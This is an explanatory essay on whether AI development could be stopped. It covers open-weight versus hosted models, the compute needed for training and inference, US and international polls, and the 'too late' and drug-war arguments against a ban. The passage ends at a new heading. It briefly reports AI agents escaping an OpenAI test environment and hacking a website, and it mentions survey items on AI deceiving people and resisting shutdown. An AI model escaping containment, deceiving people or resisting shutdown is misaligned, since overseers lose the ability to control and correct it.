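# Can AI be stopped once it is built? The argument that it is too late, and the comparison with drug prohibition

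## What "stopping AI" can mean

In public debate, artificial intelligence (AI) now usually means the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of the people who build these models fear that later versions will escape human control. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Such fears have led to a dispute over whether anyone could stop the technology if the fears proved right.

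In *Man versus machine in the age of AI*, the commentator Mohamed Chebaro asked the usual question of whether the warning has come too late or there is still time to reverse course. He thought the industry had become "too big to slow down". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, thinks the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

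People who argue about this often have different things in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about a 2023 debate on pausing AI, reports that the participants, all of whom thought AI dangerous, could not agree on what a "pause" was. One of them, David Manheim, concluded afterwards that many opponents had been attacking something other than what the supporters proposed. "Stopping AI" is at least as loose. It can mean any of these:

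1. erasing the knowledge of how to build AI, which would take control over what people know and publish;
2. withdrawing a model that the public can download, which would take control over every copy of a computer file;
3. switching off a model that its developer still holds, which would take control over the data centres where it runs;
4. preventing the training of more capable models, which would take control over specialised chips;
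5. ending everyday use, which would take control over users.

### How a model is made and run

A model of this type is essentially a very long list of numbers. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares them to dials. During training, the model processes huge amounts of text while an algorithm turns billions or trillions of dials until the model gets good at predicting what comes next. The final settings are the model's weights. They encode most of what the model can do, so anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model.

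Running a trained model is called inference. When someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, the computer passes the request through the model's weights to produce an answer, without changing the weights. Training and inference both need computing power, or "compute". Most of it comes from AI chips, which do many simple calculations at once and are often graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers keep thousands of these chips in data centres and, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* describes, divide them between research, training and serving customers.

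Training begins with pre-training, which takes weeks or months and gives the model its broad stock of information. Post-training then adapts the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

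The rest of the dispute depends a great deal on what the developer does with the finished weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and lets customers send requests to it, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, run and alter. Some developers also publish their training data and code, but many do not, and James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University whom Krywko interviewed, warns against treating "open weight" as a synonym for "open source".

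### Many chips to train, a few to run

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, but the trained model can run on only a few. Both figures come from *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. The training figure does not depend on that outlook, since *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives a range of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for pre-training.

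The gap comes from the amount of text that has to pass through the weights. Beam, an open-weight model that Reflection AI released in October 2026, was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each token takes roughly three times as much computation in training as in inference, because the computer must also work out how to correct the weights. By that rule of thumb, pre-training Beam took about as much computation as 71 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. A user who asked for a hundred such answers a day would need nearly two million years to use that much computation. This excludes a later stage of training, which occupied about 10,500 chips for four weeks.

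Running a model, by contrast, mainly requires enough memory to hold its weights. Meta's Muse Spark Open, which came out a day before Beam, has 816 billion weights, or 816 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) reports that two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers, with 512 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the whole model. Four smaller ones can too, for roughly $38,000 in total, which is too much for most hobbyists but affordable for an ordinary business. Kimi K3, a larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and would not fit on the same pair of machines even at half a byte per weight.

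A few chips are enough to run one copy for a few users, but serving the public takes far more. If a hundred million people each asked Beam for ten of those thousand-token answers a day, they would use as much computation in about ten weeks as its pre-training did. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, as Krywko recounts, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that inference accounts for 44 per cent of OpenAI's total compute.

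Newer methods also narrow the gap between the computation needed to train a model and the computation needed to run it. Many recent models work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better on hard problems when they can use more computation. Barnett notes that if some dangerous ability appeared only after very heavy use of this kind, it might still be out of reach for anyone without a large cluster. Running a single copy still takes far less computation than training the model, but a person with a desktop computer can't necessarily get everything the model can do at scale.

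### Two firms, two models

Two hypothetical small accountancy firms use AI for the same chores, such as writing letters to clients and checking spreadsheets. One pays a monthly fee for a chatbot, a closed model that runs in its developer's data centres. The other has bought two Mac Studios and downloaded Muse Spark Open. Governments then decide that AI has become too dangerous and must stop.

Governments could not erase the knowledge of how to build either model, because it has already been published and read. Reflection's report on Beam runs to more than 150 pages and covers the choice of data, the training methods and the arrangement of the chips. Moonshot published a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure along with the weights of Kimi K3, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Governments could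 perhaps slow further advances. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists bans on particular lines of research and the tracking of key researchers among the possible measures. Someone who has read the Beam report still needs chips to build a model, which is why serious proposals to stop AI rarely depend on suppressing what people already know.

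An order to withdraw published weights would concern only the firm with the Macs, and it would come too late for that firm. Meta could delete the file from its own pages, but it would then have to persuade other companies to do the same. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) names four sites that offer the weights and seven more services that run the model for customers. Even if they all complied, the copy in the accountants' office would still work. Removing the weights from the big hosting sites does hinder casual users, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, but it cannot recall every copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of such models as spreading "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released".

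Switching off the other firm's chatbot would be easier. Its developer would stop answering requests, and the accountants, who never had the weights, would get an error message. The developer would presumably still have the weights, so this is a weaker act than destroying the model. It is not obvious what the same order would mean for the firm across the street. Ahead of a conference in December 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026) asked what a shutdown duty in California would mean for weights that a developer had already released.

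The set of AI abilities that a developer can switch off also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. If that lag persists, an ability that a developer can switch off this winter will be in a downloadable model by next summer, unless the makers of open models withhold it.

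A ban on training more capable models would leave both firms working as before, except that the accountants would get no better version. Advocates of a ban stress this. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that under a ban "ChatGPT wouldn't change quite so often" and that most people would not feel the effects. To enforce such a ban, governments would have to control large numbers of chips and the supply chains that produce them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" based on these controls. Large clusters of chips are conspicuous. The biggest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, draws about 1.1 gigawatts of electricity and cost $35 billion.

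Someone with the weights of an open model can train it further, and the Beam report found that its model was still improving as Reflection put more compute into the later stage of training, with no sign of a plateau. Barnett and colleagues therefore treat limits on post-training as a separate task from limits on training as a whole. A ban on new training also helps only if the danger lies in models that do not exist yet, which much of the public argument overlooks. If an existing model proved catastrophic, governments would have to control inference as well, down to clusters about as small as the one in the accountants' office. Barnett considers that so much harder that avoiding the training of such a model is "far less costly".

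Finally, ending everyday use would mean reaching the accountants themselves. Governments could cut off the hosted chatbot through the handful of companies that run such services, but to stop use of the downloaded model they would need to know what was on the firm's computers. It is hard to establish how many people use downloaded models. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, repeats a figure of more than 10 billion downloads for Chinese open-weight models, but one person or automated system can download many times. A government could probably reduce use greatly without finding every private copy, because serving millions of people takes whole data centres even when the weights are public. Few people want to end everyday use, though Manheim came across some in the 2023 debate who wished to return to the time before GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year.

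### Four positions

Someone who pictures the Macs in the accountants' office will say AI cannot be stopped, while someone who pictures a gigawatt data centre will say it can, and both may be right. Four positions recur in the dispute, and they differ partly in which picture they start from.

One argument against trying to stop AI is that it is too late, because the methods and model weights have already spread and rival companies and states will carry on whatever anyone else decides. A related argument is that a ban would repeat the war on drugs, bringing harsh enforcement and an underground trade while AI remained available.

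Others disagree with both positions and argue that governments can still stop the part that matters most, the development of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks), for example with a treaty that caps large training runs. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti calls for a worldwide prohibition of this kind and says that it is "not about AI in general". The remaining position is to slow AI or adapt to it instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a global slowdown, Common Dreams reports, and others are working to make societies better able to withstand the harm.

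## What the public fears, and whether it thinks AI can be stopped

A government that tried to stop or slow AI would need voters to accept the consequences. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, about two weeks after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 per cent too slowly. Large majorities in both parties wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

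The apparent size of the majority for slowing AI depends on the question asked. Hendrix (2026) compared five national polls in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Between 55 and 77 per cent of respondents said either that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Poll (2026) | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US AI companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up |
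| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence" in the US is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% too quickly, 33% right pace, 6% too slowly |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is developing "too fast", "not developing fast enough" or about right | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
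| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly, 21% right pace, 1% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether US companies should stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% faster |

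CBS and Quinnipiac polled about a week apart, but their results differed by 22 points. That gap is too large to be chance, since the two margins of error combine to only about four points, and differences in wording probably explain it. Quinnipiac attached a condition to stopping and to slowing down, so a person could choose "stop" with a few months of safety tests in mind. CBS offered a stop with no end date, and far fewer people chose it. CBS also asked about AI research in general, which includes the medical research many people hope for, while Quinnipiac asked only about powerful systems.

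The other three polls did not ask what anyone should do. Someone can think that AI is moving too fast and still want American companies to carry on, for example because they expect China to overtake them otherwise. Fox News asked about the use of AI, which includes an accountant using a chatbot as well as a company training new models. Since CBS and Quinnipiac asked only about American companies, neither result shows how many people would support a slowdown that China joined.

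Politico and the polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries on 13–15 September, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results. Respondents could say that AI is good enough now and development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue for the sake of "significant benefits", according to Digi24's Romanian report, *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Among 2,064 Americans, 48 per cent chose the pause, 31 per cent chose to continue and 22 per cent did not know, as Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports. Support for the pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in the United Kingdom. Digi24 calls that a majority, but "about half" would be more accurate.

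More people support a pause when the question doesn't mention AI's benefits. In the summer of 2025, well before the company leaders' warnings, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 American adults about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". The question attributed the proposal to "some experts". Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 per cent were in favour and 16 per cent against. Politico's 48 per cent is probably a better guide to support for a real pause, because opponents would certainly talk about AI's benefits.

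None of these questions concerned published weights. The closest comes from a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, whose *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports 86 per cent support for a guaranteed off switch. Such a switch would work for hosted chatbots but not for models people have already downloaded.

### Fear, the wish for a slowdown, and fatalism

Fear of AI, the wish to slow it, and the belief that nobody can are separate attitudes, though reports on public opinion often merge them. The people the AP interviewed for its story on the poll, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, combined them in different ways. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worries that self-driving trucks will take his job and says, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque,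 also expects AI to keep progressing on its own, but the speed doesn't bother her. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, is deeply concerned about the effect on children and thinks that "we need to try to do something".

People have several fears about AI, the most ordinary of which is about work. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that 65 per cent of 2,064 American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 18 per cent expected it to increase the number. In September, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Those who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects.

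Many people now take the fear of extinction seriously too. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. A smaller share elsewhere thought destruction almost certain, and Irtafax gives an average of 12 per cent for the six countries. YouGov asked 1,287 British adults a milder question and found that 75 per cent were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, though most were only "somewhat" concerned.

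People who fear AI do not always want to pause it. In the Politico poll, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (the total of three answers), but only 48 per cent wanted a pause. So at least 15 per cent of the sample saw such a risk and did not choose a pause.

CBS's findings help to explain why 43 per cent of its respondents wanted to slow AI development and only 12 per cent wanted to stop it. Most thought that the United States needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China, and many hoped for medical and scientific breakthroughs. The two groups form a majority only when combined. Irtafax reports that nearly half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters thought that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even at some risk. According to Digi24, however, majorities in several of the six countries would accept falling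 behind if it meant a safer and more responsible approach.

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want a slowdown, though the gap is smaller than one might expect from American politics. In the CBS poll, 68 per cent of Democrats and 41 per cent of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. But in each of the three other polls for which Hendrix gives party figures, a majority of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. Ordinary Republicans therefore seem to hold a quite different view from Trump, who has rejected calls for a slowdown.

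### Does the public think AI can be stopped?

Representative surveys that ask people directly whether AI can be stopped are hard to find. The polls above ask whether it is moving too fast, how dangerous it is and what companies should do. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports an August 2025 poll by Reuters and Ipsos in which 67 per cent of more than 4,400 adults thought that AI would have consequences beyond our control. People who think this are not necessarily fatalists. They may want to stop AI for that reason, and may think that governments can.

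A survey for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants tighter control of AI, comes closer. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports interviews with 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Of these, 67 per cent expected someone to develop "superhuman AI", which the survey described in much the same terms as superintelligence. A further 23 per cent expected something to prevent it, and 11 per cent were not sure.

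The 67 per cent are not all fatalists, since some may think that governments could stop superhuman AI but will not try, and others may want it to be built. The 23 per cent includes people who thought that technical obstacles would get in the way, so it does not measure belief in government action alone. The preamble may also have pushed answers towards development, because it told respondents that several companies were working on superhuman AI and that many researchers thought it might follow within months or weeks of AI that matches human experts.

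Still, many respondents expected an outcome they had reservations about. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Since 67 per cent expected superhuman AI to arrive, at least 31 per cent must have held both views. Some of them may have expected the proof of safety to come first, in which case they had no reason for despair. But about half of all respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards.

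These expectations vary with knowledge of AI, but the pattern partly reverses when people rate their own knowledge. The institute tested respondents on what current AI can do, and 77 per cent of those with high scores expected superhuman AI, compared with 54 per cent of those with low scores. Yet 36 per cent of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge thought that something would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 17 per cent of those who claimed a basic understanding. These results don't establish whether knowing more about AI makes people more or less fatalistic.

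### The Live Science reader poll

In September 2025, Afifi-Sabet's *Do you think we should stop the progress of AI* asked readers of the website Live Science to vote on whether humanity should stop AI before it becomes a threat to the species. The poll is reputed to show that the public thinks it is too late, but the question was whether people should stop AI, not whether they can.

Live Science later published the results in *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, whose headline adds that readers believe it is too late to stop AI. Of the 1,787 readers who had voted by then, 46 per cent said that we must stop AI development now, and 30 per cent wanted to delay it until proper safeguards exist. Nine per cent thought that the benefits would outweigh the risks, and 5 per cent thought that AI would never reach the feared level. The article does not account for the remaining 10 per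 cent.

The claim that it is "too late" comes from the comments under the poll. Live Science says that most of the commenters thought things had already gone too far. One of those it quotes is glad to be old enough to miss the catastrophe, another wrote the line about the genie, and a third calls AI "an international arms race" and sees no good way to stop it. But other commenters thought the fears overblown, and one proposed heavy taxes on closed models. None of the quoted comments compares AI with drugs. The comparison is instead with electricity, which people also greeted with dire predictions.

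The headline combines a vote by 1,787 people with the opinions of a much smaller group who wrote in. Neither group represents the public. Readers of a science website who choose to vote on whether AI threatens humanity are likely to have strong views, and 46 per cent of the voters wanted to stop AI now, nearly four times the 12 per cent that CBS found a year later. In total, 76 per cent voted to stop or delay AI. Some of them may have thought this was hopeless, but they could not say so in the vote.

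### Whether warnings raise anxiety

Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, thinks that warnings from people who build AI, like those of September 2026, frighten the public rather than reassure it that someone responsible is in charge. He wrote *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) two days after Anthropic's chief executive published a call for slower progress, and in it he asks whether any safeguards will be enough to keep AI under human control.

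The polls give this claim little support so far. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. In October, after the warnings, the same pollster again found 71 per cent, though this time among registered voters. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63 per cent, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64 per cent in September. Pew's figure might have been a little higher without the "not sure" option, which 16 per cent chose.

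These measures of anxiety are crude, because a person who already thought in May that AI was moving too fast could have become terrified by October without changing their answer. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which appeared in the week of the warnings, reports growing worry, but worry was growing anyway. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Among adults under 30, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36 to 47 per cent in a year, according to Gallup (2026).

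Even a clear jump in September would be hard to interpret. Gardels opens with the news that AI agents had escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and hacked a website, and people may have found that more alarming than anything a chief executive wrote about it. Month-to-month comparisons can't separate the effect of the news from the effect of the warnings, but a pollster could do so by showing the warnings to a randomly chosen half of a sample and comparing the two halves' answers.

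### Whether powerlessness keeps people from acting

Fatalism would matter politically if it kept people from demanding anything. Political scientists call a person's sense that they can influence government "political efficacy". People with little of it tend to vote and campaign less, but the causation is unclear and may also run the other way, since people who stay out of politics have fewer chances to see participation work.

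In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the respondents with high test scores were the most likely to expect superhuman AI and also the most likely to object to it. Of this group, 79 per cent called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop it, against 48 per cent of the group with low scores. Support for stronger regulation also rose with the scores. The scores are not a neutral measure, because the test asked whether AI can already deceive people and resist shutdown, and anyone who gets those questions right has some reason to worry. Telling a pollster that one wants regulation also takes much less effort than campaigning for it.

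Concern about AI does not yet seem to carry much political weight. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last among 13 issues they cared about, although half thought it was moving too fast. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former candidate for Congress and a target of the AI industry, so its sponsor had no obvious reason to want AI at the bottom. People may rank AI last because they think nothing can be done about it, or because they care more about prices or health care. The AI Policy Institute found that 74 per cent expected AI to become a more important political issue.

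Some of the powerlessness people express may have more to do with politicians than with technology. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well. Stewart, the teacher who wants something done, told the AP that she did not think the Democrats would do better than the Republicans, and that people in Washington were mostly out for themselves. She may well believe that a determined government could slow AI down, but not expect the country to have such a government.

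## The case that AI cannot be stopped and that a ban would repeat the war on drugs

The readers who told Live Science that it was too late to stop AI gave their reasons in a line or two. Executives, politicians and essayists have made the same case at greater length, and they draw on four premises:

1. The methods for building AI are public, and nobody can make the world unlearn them.
2. Software copies at almost no cost, so a model that gets out once is out for good.
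3. Any company or country that holds back will lose to a rival that does not.
4. Too many people want AI for a ban to hold.

Few people spell out all four, and each one bears on a different kind of stopping.

### What each premise covers

William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, used the first two when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," he said, as quoted in Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). He added that AI algorithms were available to all and that people could send AI software anywhere in the world at the press of a button.

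He was right about the algorithms. Training relies on backpropagation, a procedure for working out how much each weight contributed to a model's errors. Researchers discovered it independently several times between 1970 and 1986, when it caught on. If a government had suppressed one of those discoveries, someone else would have made the next. So the first premise rules out erasing the knowledge but leaves open a ban on training, which would work by controlling the chips.

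Some opponents of a ban stretch the premise to cover training as well. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, objects in ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) to outlawing "the advancement of knowledge itself". Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, a trade-press summary of his argument, likens a ban to outlawing mathematics. But a cap on training runs would leave the mathematics legal. A researcher could publish a new method and still need permission to try it on 100,000 chips.

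Castro's objection that superintelligence isn't a single product is stronger. The commentator Sam Raus points out in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) that the term has no agreed technical or legal definition. A legislature would have to base the ban on something it could measure, such as the amount of computation in a training run, and defend that choice.

The second premise, about copying, applies to models whose weights somebody has published or stolen. That is why nobody could recall Muse Spark Open from the accountants' two Macs. The premise does not apply to a model nobody has trained yet, because there is no file to copy.

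Muhammad Amir, who studies international security at Deakin University in Australia, makes a related point about abilities in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He recalls that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic replied that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that officials had flagged. Anthropic disabled its models for every customer, but other companies' models could still do the same thing.

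The copying premise would matter more if training became small and hard to detect. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes most AI policy as assuming "Big Compute", where the dangerous models are closed and run on large clusters that governments can track. It lists developments that weaken this assumption, including small models, hidden models and decentralised processes. If these go far enough, a training run would be as hard for an inspector to find as a copied file.

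The third premise, about rivals, is an argument against one country stopping alone. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States and to pause advanced AI until a regulator had set safety rules. In a statement from ITIF (2026), Castro answered that a halt in the United States would not make China stop. Raus thinks a domestic ban would hold the United States back while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek kept going.

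But the bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* explains. An opponent who thinks this part would fail has to argue that rivals would refuse to sign or would cheat, and Raus makes that argument in only one sentence. The bill is still in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

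The fourth premise, about demand, is most convincing for everyday use. Police1's *Why blanket AI bans create more risk than they prevent* (2026), written for American police officers, describes a hypothetical department that forbids all AI while its commanders polish their memos with Grammarly, an AI writing aid. A patrol officer rushing to finish reports before a shift ends will be tempted to use a chatbot on a personal phone. The article concludes that blanket bans "do not eliminate use" but hide it. It doesn't count how many officers do this, but the scenario is easy to believe.

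The officer would be quite happy with a chatbot from last year, though. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) attributes the demand for superintelligence to investors who expect enormous profits and armed forces that fear falling behind. Both have far more money than the officer, but the investors have addresses, shareholders and budgets that governments already supervise, and the armed forces are part of government. Even if officers would not give up their chatbots, it doesn't follow that these groups would refuse to give up on superintelligence if the law required it.

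The premises are much stronger together than apart. A government that cannot erase the knowledge has to control the chips. It can do that at home but needs other governments to do the same abroad. If one refuses and a company there publishes its model's weights, the model can easily spread everywhere, and people in the country that held back will want it. That country then ends up with the dangerous model anyway, somewhat later and with no say in how it was built. If no government refused, the argument would be much weaker, because easy copying and strong demand can only spread models that somebody has trained.

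### Senators, an accelerationist and a critic of AI

People who think AI is unstoppable feel very differently about it. Dally's employer sells the chips that companies use to train AI, so a limit on training would cost it money. That doesn't make him wrong, and senators with no such interest said much the same. Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, used the same genie image at an earlier hearing. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared the situation to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

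Leach studied six of the subcommittee's hearings from 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, and sorted passages of a few lines each into themes. Leach concludes that senators adopted three ideas from the technology industry: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are serving the national interest by building it. Leach thinks the belief that AI is inevitable narrowed what the senators would consider. Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and knew that experts had asked for a pause, but set the idea aside.

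The quotations fit this reading, but they can't show that the industry's talk changed anyone's mind. Blumenthal may have just been predicting what Congress would do, and since he complained about a lack of law enforcers, he presumably wanted more of them. He had also heard from the other side, since Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, testified at the same hearing.

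Leach also notes that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable and yet so delicate that regulation might stall it. Both claims can be true if AI will advance somewhere in the world while regulation holds back American companies. But anyone who argues this concedes that a government can stop the companies in its own territory, so the claim that AI is inevitable then depends entirely on rivals abroad.

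Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, welcome the same prediction. The Mindplex essay responds to the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Its author believes that humanity has a cosmic duty to create "superintelligent mind children" and calls any attempt to stop this futile. As evidence, the essay cites the institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause and gathered more than 30,000 signatures but had no visible effect on the companies.

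That is good evidence about how companies respond to petitions, but their response to a law is untested. The letter asked them to pause voluntarily and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they did not, and no government imposed one.

Alice Cecile, a programmer who trained as an ecologist, reaches a similar conclusion without enthusiasm. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, Cecile (2026) blames AI for surveillance, propaganda, the loss of jobs and skills, and carbon emissions. The essay is for people who agree and therefore refuse to use AI. Cecile tells them that "we cannot uninvent it", that a boycott will not make it disappear, and that governments can barely regulate it "in any way that matters". Cecile argues that these efforts might help but will not be enough, so people who hate AI should adapt to it and try to shape what it becomes, even if they never use it.

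Cecile's essay is harder to dismiss than Dally's testimony because Cecile has no product to sell. But the essay is mostly about everyday use and about knowledge. Cecile places fears of human extinction somewhere between "worrying and delusional", and so has little reason to ask whether a treaty could prevent the training of a superintelligence. Someone could agree with Cecile about boycotts and still think such a treaty would work.

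### The drug-war argument, step by step

People who compare a ban on AI with the war on drugs think it would fail to stop AI and make things worse. They have argued this most fully in comment threads on internet forums about AI risk, often in reply to someone who had cited the control of nuclear weapons as a model.

People who argue that AI cannot be stopped begin with the companies that inspectors can find. They say a company with a huge number of chips and a large staff is about as easy to regulate as a pharmaceutical company, so a ban would affect the biggest developers first, and those developers would probably obey it.

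Under a ban, people who still wanted to advance AI would look for methods that need few chips. The leading companies now have only limited reason to do this, because adding chips is the easiest way to get a better model. A ban would prevent that, so talent and money would go into better algorithms instead, or into software that helps an existing open-weight model improve itself.

A fixed legal limit on training compute would also prevent less as methods improved. Suppose a dangerous ability needs eight times the compute that the law allows in a training run, and better methods halve the requirement every year. After three years, anyone who can afford a run at the legal limit can have that ability. Konstantin Pilz and his co-authors describe two effects of this kind of progress in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. More groups become able to train a model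 of a given ability, and each group can train a better model than before. Without a cap, the companies with the most chips use the second effect to stay ahead, but a cap would take away their advantage in chips and let smaller groups catch up.

On this account, a ban would eventually leave the most advanced AI in the hands of small, unidentified groups working without regulators and perhaps without much interest in safety. One parallel is with cannabis. Michael Pollan's *The Botany of Desire* describes how prohibition rewarded growers for getting a stronger effect out of less weight and bulk, which hastened the breeding of today's very potent plants. Another parallel is with painkillers, which are more dangerous from a street dealer than from a pharmacy, even when the drug has the same name.

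The more careful people who argue this way accept that a ban would buy time, but doubt that it would lower the risk in the end. One worry is that a ban would turn a large share of AI researchers against the authorities while leaving the authorities without the most advanced systems. Another is that the controls would have to keep tightening until governments had to choose between restricting home computers and giving up. Some supporters of a ban agree that it could not last for ever, but think it might hold for decades and that humanity could use the time.

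Much depends on whether a ban would shift research to methods that need few chips or mostly end it. Companies already want better algorithms because these let them train a better model on the chips they have. A ban would increase the pressure to find such algorithms, but it would also take away salaries, investors and the large clusters on which researchers test new ideas. Commenters assert that the added pressure would outweigh these losses, but they offer no measurements.

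In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose gave a fuller account of how a ban might backfire, without mentioning drugs. Belrose predicted that illegal labs would open in the countries that paused and rent computing power from countries that had not. The researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for foreign companies, possibly remotely, and legal labs would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model.

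Belrose argues that a ban would get harder to enforce mainly because hardware gets cheaper. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. When the ban ended, developers could put all that extra power into training at once, and AI might advance too quickly for anyone to correct its faults.

Belrose assumed that only some countries would join a pause and that it would leave chip production alone, because Belrose thought politicians were likely to deliver that kind of pause. The argument depends heavily on those assumptions. An illegal lab cannot rent foreign chips if the foreign government is enforcing the same ban, and chip production need not continue unchecked if the ban covers it. Belrose thought such a ban unlikely, and also undesirable, because the body enforcing it worldwide might become a permanent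 tyranny.

### Raids and underground labs

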